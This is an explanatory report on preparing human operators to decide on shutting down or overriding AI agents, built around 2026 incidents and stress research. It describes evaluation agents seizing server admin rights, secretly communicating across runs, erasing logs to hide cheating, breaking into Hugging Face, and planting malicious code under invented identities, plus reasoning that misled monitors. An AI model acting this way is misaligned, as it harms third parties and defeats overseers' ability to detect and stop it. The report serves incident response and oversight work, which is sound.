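# Preparing human operators to make sound shutdown and override decisions during AI incidents

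## The decision to stop or overrule an AI system

A shutdown decision is the choice to pause, end or isolate a running AI system, or to leave it running. An override is a human decision to block or replace one of the system's actions or recommendations. An operator is anyone on duty with the power to stop or overrule the system, such as an on-call engineer, an evaluation lead or a security responder. These decisions have become harder since companies began to run AI models as agents. An agent is a model that has tools (a command line, a browser, some passwords) and works towards a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. An agent that goes wrong may carry on competently with something nobody asked for, whereas ordinary software that fails tends to crash or return a wrong value.

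In a typical case, a monitoring tool alerts an on-call engineer at an AI laboratory, when few colleagues are awake, that an agent under evaluation has been probing other machines on the internal network. The agent's task is a cybersecurity test, so the probing may be part of its task, or the agent may have left the test and started probing the laboratory's own systems. The engineer has some logs, a chat channel and perhaps half an hour to decide. Responders at OpenAI faced much the same alert on 27 June 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report on what followed, on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, and in July agents from the company's evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

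### The range of stopping actions

"Shutting it down" suggests one switch. In practice the engineer has a range of actions, with different effects and prices.

| Action | Effect | Price or remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Staff follow the logs more closely; nothing changes for the agent | Any harm under way continues |
| Restrict access | The agent loses a password, a tool or a network route, and the run goes on | The agent may find another route |
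| Pause | The run freezes in a state from which it can resume | Lost time and idle machines |
| End the run | The process stops for good | Unfinished work, and possibly evidence that nobody saved |
| Isolate machines | Servers lose their network connection | Other jobs on the same servers suffer too |
| Withdraw the model | Users, or the laboratory's own staff, can no longer run it | Every product and customer that depends on it |
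| Restart | The system goes back to work | The incident may repeat if its cause remains |

Most of these actions have narrow and broad versions. In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer from the research group CSET, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji note that a network block can cover one address or many, and a power cut can take out one chip or a whole data centre. The broader the action, the more it disrupts things unrelated to the incident. The idea of a graded response predates the current agents and appears in *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which proposed an incident response framework for models whose dangers emerge only after release.

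Restricting an agent's access may create a risk that pausing it avoids, even though restriction seems like the cautious middle choice. OpenAI traces part of the July incident to tasks that agents could not complete with the tools they had. In May 2026, an agent that needed online files but had no internet connection tried to compromise an internal software server to get them. Taking a tool away in the middle of a run could likewise leave a persistent agent with a goal and no permitted way to reach it.

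Restarting an AI system deserves as much thought as stopping it. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes containment, which halts an incident, from "threat neutralization", which removes its cause, and argues that lifting containment before the cause is removed returns operators to the original problem. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July 2026 after repairing a compromised server, and by the next day agents had reached the internet by a new route.

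### Who holds the powers

OpenAI, an AI laboratory, lets the staff who respond to alerts stop a run themselves. Its automated monitors now scan its models' written reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If those who respond cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end evaluations when nobody responds. OpenAI has also committed to clarifying who may make consequential decisions, including terminating activity, isolating systems and approving a restart, which suggests that this was not clear to everyone in July.

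An outside evaluation body, such as a government institute that tests models before release, usually controls little beyond its own test machines. Its staff can end their runs and disconnect their servers. If the model itself has to be withdrawn, they need to reach someone at the developer who can withdraw it.

A company that only uses AI can cut an agent off from its files and cancel the passwords it issued, but the model often runs on someone else's computers. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) divides the remaining powers between developers, who can restrict or revoke access to a model, and providers of computing power, who can suspend the hardware. Feldgoise and colleagues note that the "intervention owner", the party with technical control over a given switch, may not be the developer or owner of the technology. Whoever orders a stop therefore has to know where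 the incident originates, which action would halt it with the least disruption, who owns the control and how to reach them, and how to check that the action worked. Contact details should be collected in advance so that operators don't spend the first minutes of an incident looking for them. Some recent policy proposals would also let government officials order a stop.

Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer, writes in the opinion piece *Thought for the week* that many organisations have rehearsed their plans for ransomware and stolen data, but few have updated them for AI incidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists fragmented accountability among its main findings.

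### Needless stops and missed stops

An operator can err by stopping a system that was doing no harm (a needless stop) or by leaving a system running that should have been stopped (a missed stop). Similarly, an operator deciding whether to override a system can block a sound recommendation or accept a bad one.

A needless stop wastes computing time and delays results, and some evaluations have to restart from the beginning. If the system serves customers, they lose the service. Over time, a run of false alarms plausibly also makes on-call operators more likely to dismiss the next alert. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warns of a similar effect from "crying wolf" in public debate: if people declare a loss of control over events that fall well short of one, others will come to dismiss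 the whole danger as speculative.

The harm from a missed stop has no obvious limit, and it can affect others who had no part in the decision, as it did Hugging Face. Delay also makes stopping harder. When OpenAI's responders moved to contain the agents on 20 July, they had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail altogether if an AI system gains control over significant resources before anyone detects the problem.

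Whether a needless stop is worse than a failure to stop depends on the action being considered. Mistakenly pausing one test run for half an hour is a nuisance, but mistakenly shutting down a data centre is itself an incident. An organisation can work out how harmful each error would be before an incident, when there is no pressure to decide quickly.

### Why the decision is hard

Agents work faster than people can read. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved in the OpenAI incident between 7 and 13 July. Spending five minutes on each agent's log would take one person 100 hours. Gruetzemacher writes that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions.

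Reading the right log may not show whether an AI system is misbehaving either, because misbehaviour can look like ordinary problem-solving. Developers reward models for finding efficient solutions. A model that earns the reward in a way its designers did not intend, for instance by looking up the answer, is "reward hacking". OpenAI concedes that in many cases it wants an intelligent agent to find hidden efficiencies and shortcuts, so the boundary is hard to draw even in training, when there is time to think. In a cybersecurity evaluation, the agent is assigned to break into systems, and the engineer has to judge from the same kind of evidence whether it is targeting the right ones.

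*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether these are "explicit or implicit". A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. These categories are sensible for an investigator a week later, but they are less help to the engineer on duty, who has to decide, while the agent is still running, what counts as "significant" and which policies were implicit.

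Operators may also have only part of the evidence. An alert picks up one trace of what an agent did, and another team may have other traces. Agents can interfere with the record too, so a clean log is weaker reassurance than it seems. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator.

The losses from stopping an AI system are easier to see than the harm it prevents, which pushes uncertain operators towards waiting. Whoever stops a run can expect its owner to ask why in the morning, and the lost hours will be easy to count. If the stop prevented a break-in, nobody will see the break-in, and the operator may never be sure that there would have been one.

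### Some terms from research on training

Acute stress is a short-term mental and physical reaction to demands that seem greater than a person can cope with. The alert described above, with unclear evidence and an expensive run at stake, could easily cause it. Training is organised instruction or practice meant to improve how someone performs a task. Researchers judge it by transfer, which is its effect on performance in a different setting, especially the real one. Training has failed to transfer if an engineer does well in an exercise but freezes when a real page arrives.

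Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the real task in its equipment, mental demands or emotional pressure. A simulation can match the task closely in one of these respects and poorly in another. For example, a perfect copy of the monitoring screen, used on a quiet afternoon with nothing at stake, reproduces the equipment but hardly any of the pressure.

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants say what they would do as a scenario unfolds. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. Halfway through, a freely downloadable rival model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards.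 In a live drill, participants use the real tools, or working copies, under time pressure. An engineer would have to find the right run among hundreds, issue the stop command and confirm that the agent had stopped.

### What the emergency-preparedness reports recommend

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups asked how governments and developers should prepare for an AI system that escapes human control. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They want developers to write well-defined escalation protocols, test them in regular training exercises, and prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. The European exercises give some support to the point about thresholds. Shamir and colleagues report that, without agreed triggers, the officials spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

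Stix and colleagues divide losses of control into three degrees, based on severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of the work, calls for a different response to each, since treating them alike invites overreaction to small failures and too little preparation for large ones. The practical advice is mostly preventive: modeling the threats in each setting, giving AI systems only the permissions the task needs, and keeping emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect. An on-call engineer will mostly face deviations and will have trouble telling which of them are about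 to get worse.

Gruetzemacher goes furthest in removing the human from the decision. He divides incidents into accidental ones, such as automated systems setting each other off, and adversarial ones, in which an AI system intentionally works against human control. For accidental incidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs installed in advance and easy to reset, modelled on trading halts in stock markets or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. For adversarial incidents, he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each properly authorised, which stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. He divides each type of incident into three severity classes, the lowest of which covers anything a developer can handle within a single facility.

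Circuit breakers can reduce the need for trained operators where a measurable limit separates safe from unsafe. They are a worse fit for the alert from the cybersecurity test, because a cut-off sensitive enough to catch the stray agent might also stop agents doing their assigned work. Gruetzemacher himself considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for the most drastic shutdowns because of the harm a false positive would cause. His framework also excludes detection and verification, which are the engineer's main problem. People still have to work out whether an incident is accidental or adversarial and approve the restart.

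Existing recommendations give little detail on how to train the person who makes this decision. NIST, NSA and CISA ask for drills and simulations in a single sentence. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* favours regular tabletop simulations so that staff remember the protocols. Somani and colleagues' exercises test the protocol at least as much as the person. These sources leave open how much pressure an exercise should carry, how to score a reasonable decision that turned out badly, and how often to repeat the practice. RAND's published exercises do not answer these questions because they focus on policymakers. In *Infinite Potential*, for example, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a simulated national security crisis four times, and the participants wished they had a detailed response plan prepared in advance. An engineer with a stop command and thirty minutes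 to decide whether to use it has a different job. Most research on preparing people for that kind of job has involved pilots, soldiers, reactor crews, police officers and medical teams.

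## Stop decisions in the incidents of summer 2026

The alert of 27 June was one of several points at which someone at OpenAI could have stopped the agents. The company's technical report and its shorter blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give enough dates and times to follow each human decision. Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI itself. Greenblatt and two colleagues spent six days on the company's premises and read agents' transcripts, but the agreed scope of their investigation did not include how OpenAI's staff handled the incident.

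### OpenAI, May to July

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on Artifactory, an internal server that supplies software packages. Agents in separate runs should have had no contact with one another. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't name the team or record any decision that followed, so it's hard to tell whether the team reported what it saw and nobody acted, or never reported it.

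The alert of 27 June concerned a port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points to see which are open. On-call responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software, and advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice, say who received it, or mention a lesser step such as a pause. A plausible reason for the advice is that a port sweep seemed normal for agents told to break into systems. But tracing an alert to a known source doesn't show that the activity is harmless. The day before, agents had obtained administrator rights over Artifactory, and they went on using them for another week.

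OpenAI writes that the responders linked the port sweep to an evaluation "using Artifactory as an improvised message board". Its account doesn't make entirely clear whether they recognised the message board that day or the company added the description later. If they did, they knew perhaps the most important fact about the incident two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked Artifactory out. Responders looking into the outage the next day found an unauthorised user account and other signs of a takeover. This time they opened a security incident, took the server offline, saved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. They correctly treated the event as a break-in on a server, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board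 or see what communication between agents implied, although one team had seen it in May. Rebuilding the server also happened to wipe the board, so the live system no longer contained the clearest sign that the agents were cooperating.

Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart. Its staff had closed the route the agents used to gain administrator rights, but nothing in the company's account suggests that anyone had worked out why agents in separate runs were helping one another take over a server. Another hint came on 6 July, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed about twelve hours after it came online. OpenAI lists these attempts in its timeline but doesn't say whether anyone noticed them at the time. An attempt succeeded just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

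OpenAI records no decision about the agents for the next eleven days, because nobody there knew there was one to make. The company had tools for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. Agents first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's production machines on 11 July. Many of the runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons Greenblatt could not establish, and the agents' messages dwindled the following day. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. According to a headline in iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026), sources told journalists Satter, Seetharaman and Cai that OpenAI did not notice for a week. That roughly fits OpenAI's own dates.

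The alert that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned unusual use of Artifactory's access rights. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. The agents were busy in between:

| Time (UTC), 19 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents have read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors |
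| 15:59 | Agents control one of the machines underneath the test environment |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs |

Responders deleted that administrator account at 00:55 the next morning. They then blocked the evaluation from starting anywhere in the company, and by 23 July they believed they had shut down every workload using that family of models. On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the main model involved. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. The shutdown therefore took ten days, most of which went on identifying what needed to be shut down.

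### The UK AI Security Institute, 25 to 28 July

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity challenge on seven models, with 122 runs in all. Internet access had deliberately been switched on and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it.

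On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code on a real project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had declared an incident, ended every run and isolated the machines. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the institute cut off all users' access to the models later that day and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre.

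That decision was fast and apparently clean, but the activity had begun on 25 July. AISI concedes that it relied on general network monitoring and that a tool built to watch the evaluation could have raised the alarm sooner. A member of the public was quicker in one respect, warning on the project's page that the code contained malware while the agent was still active there and able to deny it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, shows this from the institute's technical paper.

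AISI also faults an earlier decision, which no responder on 28 July could have undone. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for previous generations of models, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the settings, and was most surprised by the lack of network restrictions.

### Anthropic's review

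Anthropic's incidents are less informative about live decisions, because no human is known to have interrupted them. The company reviewed 141,006 past evaluation runs in which a model might have had internet access, and *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that it found three incidents across six runs. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but a misconfigured test environment gave them access to the live internet.

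The human decision to stop came after the incidents, when Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal evaluations, as Raftari (2026) recounts in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*. Anthropic's reviewers missed a fourth incident, from January, because their first search left out some sessions. The company disclosed it in September.

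### Five kinds of failure

These decisions went wrong in different ways, and extra training for the person on call would fix only some of them.

| Failure | Clearest case | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | OpenAI, 8 to 19 July; AISI, 25 to 28 July | Better monitoring |
| Noticing without seeing the significance | OpenAI, 27 June | Training, plus access to other teams' evidence |
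| Not passing it up | OpenAI, late May | A clear duty to report, and practice in reporting |
| Restarting too early | OpenAI, 7 July | Conditions for a restart, and practice in applying them |
| Stopping slowly | OpenAI, 19 July | Tools that halt many runs at once, and drills with them |

The sorting is rough. The team that saw the message board in May may have failed to report it because its members didn't think it mattered.

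When operators fail to notice a problem, the remedy is mostly better monitoring, because practice can't help an engineer whose screen shows nothing. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI tested these on an incident it already understood, after its researchers had used hindsight to make the monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour.

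Some evidence also suggests that monitors of this sort can miss an attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the AISI incident in a simulation. They took the recorded run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, edited the model's summary of its own work, and let it continue. The edits inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample. Yet when the researchers separately asked it about the attack, it mostly answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even after they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

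The model's written reasoning was often no help. Depending on the model tested, between 11 and 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 often justified its actions with bad inferences. For example, it took the maintainer for a machine because the project contained a file meant for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's false reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

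This is consistent with OpenAI's more hopeful result, since OpenAI's agents wrote quite openly about cheating, whereas Mythos 5 tended to write that its targets were simulated. An engineer who reads "this is part of the exercise" in a log at five in the morning could easily accept it. Asking the model whether its target is real would also be a poor check, because Mythos 5 could answer correctly and attack anyway. Operators can practise looking first at what the agent did and to whom, and confirming independently that the target belongs to the test. The experiment is limited because the models were acting in a simulation, and some may have suspected this and behaved differently.

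Training can help most in cases like 27 June, where people looked at real evidence and drew too weak a conclusion from it. The responders seem to have stopped once they had answered "where is this coming from?" A trainer could build exercises around alerts that have a good explanation but still indicate danger. However, the responders may not have known what another team had seen in May.

Reporting upwards depends partly on rules. The team in May needed to know that it should report communication between agents, and to whom. OpenAI is now writing such reporting triggers into its response plan. Exercises involving several teams could then test whether reports reach leaders. An exercise for on-call engineers alone would have missed this failure, because the leaders who lacked the information would not have taken part.

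The people who decided on the 7 July restart had more time to think than operators have on the night of an alert. Gruetzemacher and Raftari both want the cause of a failure dealt with before a restart, and Raftari also wants a supervised attack on the repaired system to fail first. By Raftari's standard, OpenAI restarted too early. An exercise that ends when the participants press stop gives them no practice in deciding when to restart.

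The five and a half hours on 19 July are the hardest to interpret, since OpenAI doesn't break them down. Responders presumably spent some of that time investigating, some reaching people and some finding the right runs. OpenAI is now building a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company by model, task or type, which suggests that its responders had no quick way to do so in July. If so, a better stop command might have saved hours, compared with the minutes that better training would have saved. A live drill would at least have exposed the problem beforehand.

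### How OpenAI and its critics explain the failures

OpenAI mainly blames the models' training, the impossible tasks in the test and the missing safeguards, but it accepts that weak escalation of early warnings "also contributed". Its technical report, published on 26 August, says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its blog post from the same day says they "should have", which admits a mistake rather than only a missed opportunity.

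Outside commentators have put more weight on human factors. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, points to gaps in monitoring and governance and to warning signs that OpenAI missed despite having evidence of suspicious behaviour. Raftari argues that the companies had plenty of signals but no way to turn them into an alarm that obliged somebody to interrupt the run. He also blames fragmented ownership, because the evaluation, research infrastructure and security teams each had only part of the information. He wants one named incident commander with authority to pause related runs across all three teams.

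Raftari's reading fits May and June well, but fits 8 to 19 July less well because the tools that could have produced the signal weren't running on the evaluation then. He works from public documents, as everyone outside the companies must, and his proposals are so far untested.

A panellist quoted by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, took the more relaxed view that the model "did what it was told" and that the fault lay in testing and containment. The first claim is too generous, because OpenAI published reasoning in which an agent described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and considered the goal anyway. But the panellist is right that these are engineering and governance problems that people can fix, and that a company shouldn't rewrite its strategy in a panic over circumstances that may rarely recur.

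### Hindsight and response times

The advice of 27 June looks terrible now because of what happened in July. Judging whether it was unreasonable on the day would require knowing how many similar alerts OpenAI's responders had correctly dismissed, which the company hasn't published. Laboratories also don't usually publish reports on runs that someone stopped needlessly. The public record therefore contains missed stops but hardly any needless ones, and anyone who learns only from it will think that stopping is always right.

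Background rates also vary widely. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. Anthropic's first count was 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. They counted different things, and Anthropic's search was incomplete, so the gap between the true rates may be much smaller. But an operator still has more reason to suspect unsanctioned actions from a persistent model with open internet access and an almost impossible task than from a model on a routine run in a sealed environment.

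It's tempting to set AISI's one hour beside OpenAI's five and a half and conclude that AISI had the better-prepared staff. Perhaps it did, but these figures can't establish that. AISI's reviewers quickly found malicious code on a public website, which is about as clear as evidence gets. They had 122 runs to deal with, whereas Greenblatt reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. AISI's alert came on a Tuesday morning, a week after OpenAI had told the world what such agents could do. OpenAI's came on a Sunday, just after five in the morning in San Francisco, where the company is based. (The alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell on a weekend too, though OpenAI doesn't mention staffing as a factor.)

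The result also depends on which event the time is counted from. AISI ended its runs less than an hour after the alert, but about three days after the first unsanctioned action. OpenAI took more than eight days from the first theft of Hugging Face's credentials.

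## What pressure does to judgement

No public record shows how tired or alarmed OpenAI's responders were when the alert arrived on 19 July, so nobody outside the company can say whether pressure slowed them down. Research on acute stress can suggest how pressure affects people in their position, although most participants were students, with some pilots and soldiers.

In a typical experiment, one group goes through something unpleasant, another goes through a harmless version of it, and then both do the same mental task. Researchers often use the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of stony-faced judges. Others have people hold a hand in ice water. The gap between the groups is often expressed in standard deviations. A gap of −0.2 means the average stressed person does about as well as someone at the 42nd percentile of the calm group,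 and a gap of −0.5 corresponds to about the 31st percentile.

### Attention narrows

Easterbrook (1959), in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, proposed that people use less information as their arousal rises, and that they stop using peripheral information before information central to the task. This would help when they ignore only distractions, but harm their performance when they miss something relevant. Easterbrook proposed this to reconcile earlier experiments, some of which suggested that emotion organises behaviour and others that it disrupts it.

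During an AI incident, nobody knows which information is central. Narrowed attention could explain why the responders of 27 June stopped investigating once they had traced the port sweep to its source. But nothing in OpenAI's account shows that they were under stress that day, and people also overlook things when they are calm.

Psychologists came to treat Easterbrook's idea that arousal narrows attention almost as a law. Orehek (2009), in *The Role of Epistemic Motivation in the Link Between Arousal and Focus*, argues from eight studies that it needs serious qualification. So it is reasonable to expect alarm to narrow people's attention, but this isn't certain to happen to everyone.

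People can also fail to hear an alarm. *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making* describes "inattentional deafness", in which a demanding visual task leaves too little mental capacity to notice a sound. According to *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?*, pilots' failure to notice or react to alarms has contributed to a significant number of accidents. The paper also attributes this failure to frequent false alarms, which make pilots distrust the system, and to noise so stressful that many pilots first look for a way to silence it. Similarly, an engineer absorbed in one agent's log might acknowledge a second page just to silence the phone.

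People can pay close attention to something and still remember it inaccurately. *Myths of trauma memory* (Davis, Hogan and Hart, 2024) makes this argument about witnesses in sexual assault trials. People mostly remember the gist of how they interpreted an event, so an operator who took a port sweep for normal test activity may tell the next shift that the log showed normal test activity.

### People choose before they have seen the options

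Researchers gave 101 undergraduates a set of decision problems on a computer. Some worked under a stressor they could control, some under one they couldn't, and some under none. Both stressed groups were more likely than the unstressed group to answer before they had looked at every alternative, and they searched less systematically. Control over the stressor made no difference to these results. How people searched was related to whether they answered correctly.

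The students rushed even though they had no time limit. A longer deadline alone may therefore not make a stressed operator consider every possible action.

Psychologists call this hurried, disorderly search hypervigilance. But in another experiment, on a task closer to real work, people who searched this way did better than those who searched methodically. The two findings are compatible because thoroughness helps when people have a fixed list of alternatives and unlimited time, and many real tasks offer neither. An AI alert falls somewhere in between. An operator with half an hour and hundreds of logs may be able to do no better than skim them. Skimming the possible actions is harder to defend, because there are only about seven.

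Time pressure also deserves separate treatment from other kinds of stress. In *Development of Quantitative Specifications for Simulating the Stress Environment*, a meta-analysis for the US Air Force, Driskell, Mullen and colleagues (1992) examine it apart from threat, noise, fatigue and doing two tasks at once. They also analyse speed and accuracy separately, which is sensible because a deadline can make people both faster and less accurate, and a single score would hide both changes.

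### Working memory and flexible thinking suffer

The best-supported findings come from *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016), which pooled 51 experiments (2,486 participants) on the mental abilities people use to plan and control their actions.

| Ability | What it involves | Average effect of stress | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and updating it | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
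| Cognitive flexibility | Switching to a new rule or way of thinking | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
| Cognitive inhibition | Ignoring irrelevant information | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |
| Response inhibition | Holding back a habitual action | +0.30 | +0.02 to +0.57 |

These effects are small, but the effect on working memory depended on how hard the task was. Stress reduced working memory by 0.30 when the task was close to the limit of what people could hold in mind, and by 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, when it was easier. An incident with dozens of agents, several servers and a list of stolen passwords looks more like the hard task. Shields and colleagues estimate a loss of 0.52 in the best-controlled experiments with a heavy load.

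Working memory also got worse as time passed after the stressor began. This partly reflects which experiments had the best controls, so it may not be a real effect of time. If it is, an operator could be thinking less clearly an hour into an incident than in the first few minutes. Shields and colleagues also note that stress generally makes it harder to retrieve long-term memories, so an operator who memorised the shutdown procedure six months earlier may struggle to recall it.

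The finding on flexibility rests on only six experiments with 280 people, and at least one later experiment conflicts with it. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching that is not modulated* reports that people briefly switched between tasks better after stress. Researchers also disagree about inhibition. Dang (2017), in a commentary on *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argues that Shields and colleagues misclassified many of the inhibition tasks. Shields (2017), in *Response*, answers that the classification followed earlier research. Until researchers resolve this, the improvement in response inhibition is the least secure of the four results.

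Neuroscience News' *Stress Diminishes Our Capacity to Sense New Dangers* describes an experiment on flexibility that resembles the operator's problem. Participants first learned which images came with an electric shock and which were safe. On the second day, the experimenters began pairing a formerly safe image with shocks. Stressed participants reacted less to the new danger than the control group did, and a computer model of their learning suggested that stress had weakened the attention they used to update what they knew. Operators who have closed 50 harmless port-sweep alerts have similarly learned to treat those alerts as safe. If the finding carries over, stress during an incident will make them slower to notice that one is dangerous.

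### Choices under uncertainty shift, but not in one direction

Starcke and Brand's 2016 meta-analysis pooled 32 laboratory studies with 1,829 participants. Stressed people made slightly riskier, more reward-seeking choices, with an effect size of 0.17. The effect was 0.26 in tasks where taking risks was a losing strategy and 0.01 in the others. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* lists this result alongside many studies that contradict one another. In some, stress made men bolder and women more cautious. In others, it made men more cautious, made everyone more cautious, or had no effect.

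A larger meta-analysis of fear and anxiety, with 9,544 people in 68 samples, found that more fearful people took fewer risks and judged risks to be greater (a correlation of 0.22), though the results varied widely. Some of the studies compared people who were already more anxious with people who were less anxious, so the emotion may not have caused all of the difference.

Neither result shows which way an operator would lean, because stopping and waiting are both risky, and a frightened operator might avoid either.

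*Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion* (Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues, 2014) tested 75 people on gambles with known odds and gambles with unknown odds. Stress affected their choices only when the odds were known, and operators responding to an AI alert rarely know the odds.

Timing may explain some of the disagreement. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Stress Drains Decision-Making Over Time* summarises a 2017 experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, in which people were less averse to risk immediately after stress and more averse later. They also ignored the harm their choices did to others, which would matter in a case like OpenAI's, where the victim was another company. However, these findings come from one experiment.

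Some research found that stress had no effect on people's choices. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, pooled 11 studies and found that stress did not make people prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory* reports no effect on decisions that people made alone or with others. Researchers who ran an experiment with 194 people suspect that mistakes in people's choices account for some of the disagreement between studies. If stress makes choices more erratic, researchers running a small study could easily mistake that for a taste for risk or a dislike of it.

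The evidence on choice is therefore much weaker than the evidence on working memory, and trainers shouldn't assume that stressed operators become either reckless or timid. According to *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, people under threat of a shock tend to read ambiguous things, such as a surprised face, as bad. Together with the experiment on new dangers, this suggests that stress could encourage needless stops when a signal is strange and missed stops when one has always been harmless before, though nobody has tested this on operators.

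Asking operators how sure they are may not help much. In *Hot metacognition*, people who felt the stress more strongly were worse at telling their correct memories from their mistaken ones, although the group as a whole did no worse after stress than before it.

### The inverted U

In the popular account of arousal, performance rises with pressure up to a point and then falls, in an inverted U. People usually trace this to a 1908 experiment on punishment and learning in mice, which is weak evidence about how an engineer judges a log under pressure. Yerkes and Dodson gave mice an electric shock for entering the wrong box and counted how many trials they took to learn. Stronger shocks taught the mice faster when the boxes were easy to tell apart, but weaker shocks worked better when the boxes were hard to tell apart.

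The curve is also too easy to fit to any result. Unless somebody measured the pressure and named the best level beforehand, one can blame poor performance on either too little pressure or too much. Shields and colleagues' results give the curve little support. Working memory got steadily worse as the stressor became more severe, by about 0.13 for each step on a five-point scale that ran from stressful videos to a mock prisoner-of-war ordeal. But they fitted a straight line, so they could have missed a small benefit from very mild stress.

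Pressure sometimes helps. Besides the disputed gain in response inhibition, Shields and colleagues list memory for new events and decision-making among the things stress can improve. For decision-making, they cite Shields (2016) on "decision-making competence", the ability to make better real-world decisions. How people see the situation may also matter. Reviews of research on "challenge" and "threat" find that people tend to perform better when they think they can meet the demands on them than when they think they can't. The same alert at three in the morning could therefore help one engineer perform better and make another perform worse.

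### Surprise

Surprise and stress can each occur without the other, but stress makes surprise harder to handle. A surprised person has to drop one explanation and build another, which takes the working memory and flexibility that stress reduces.

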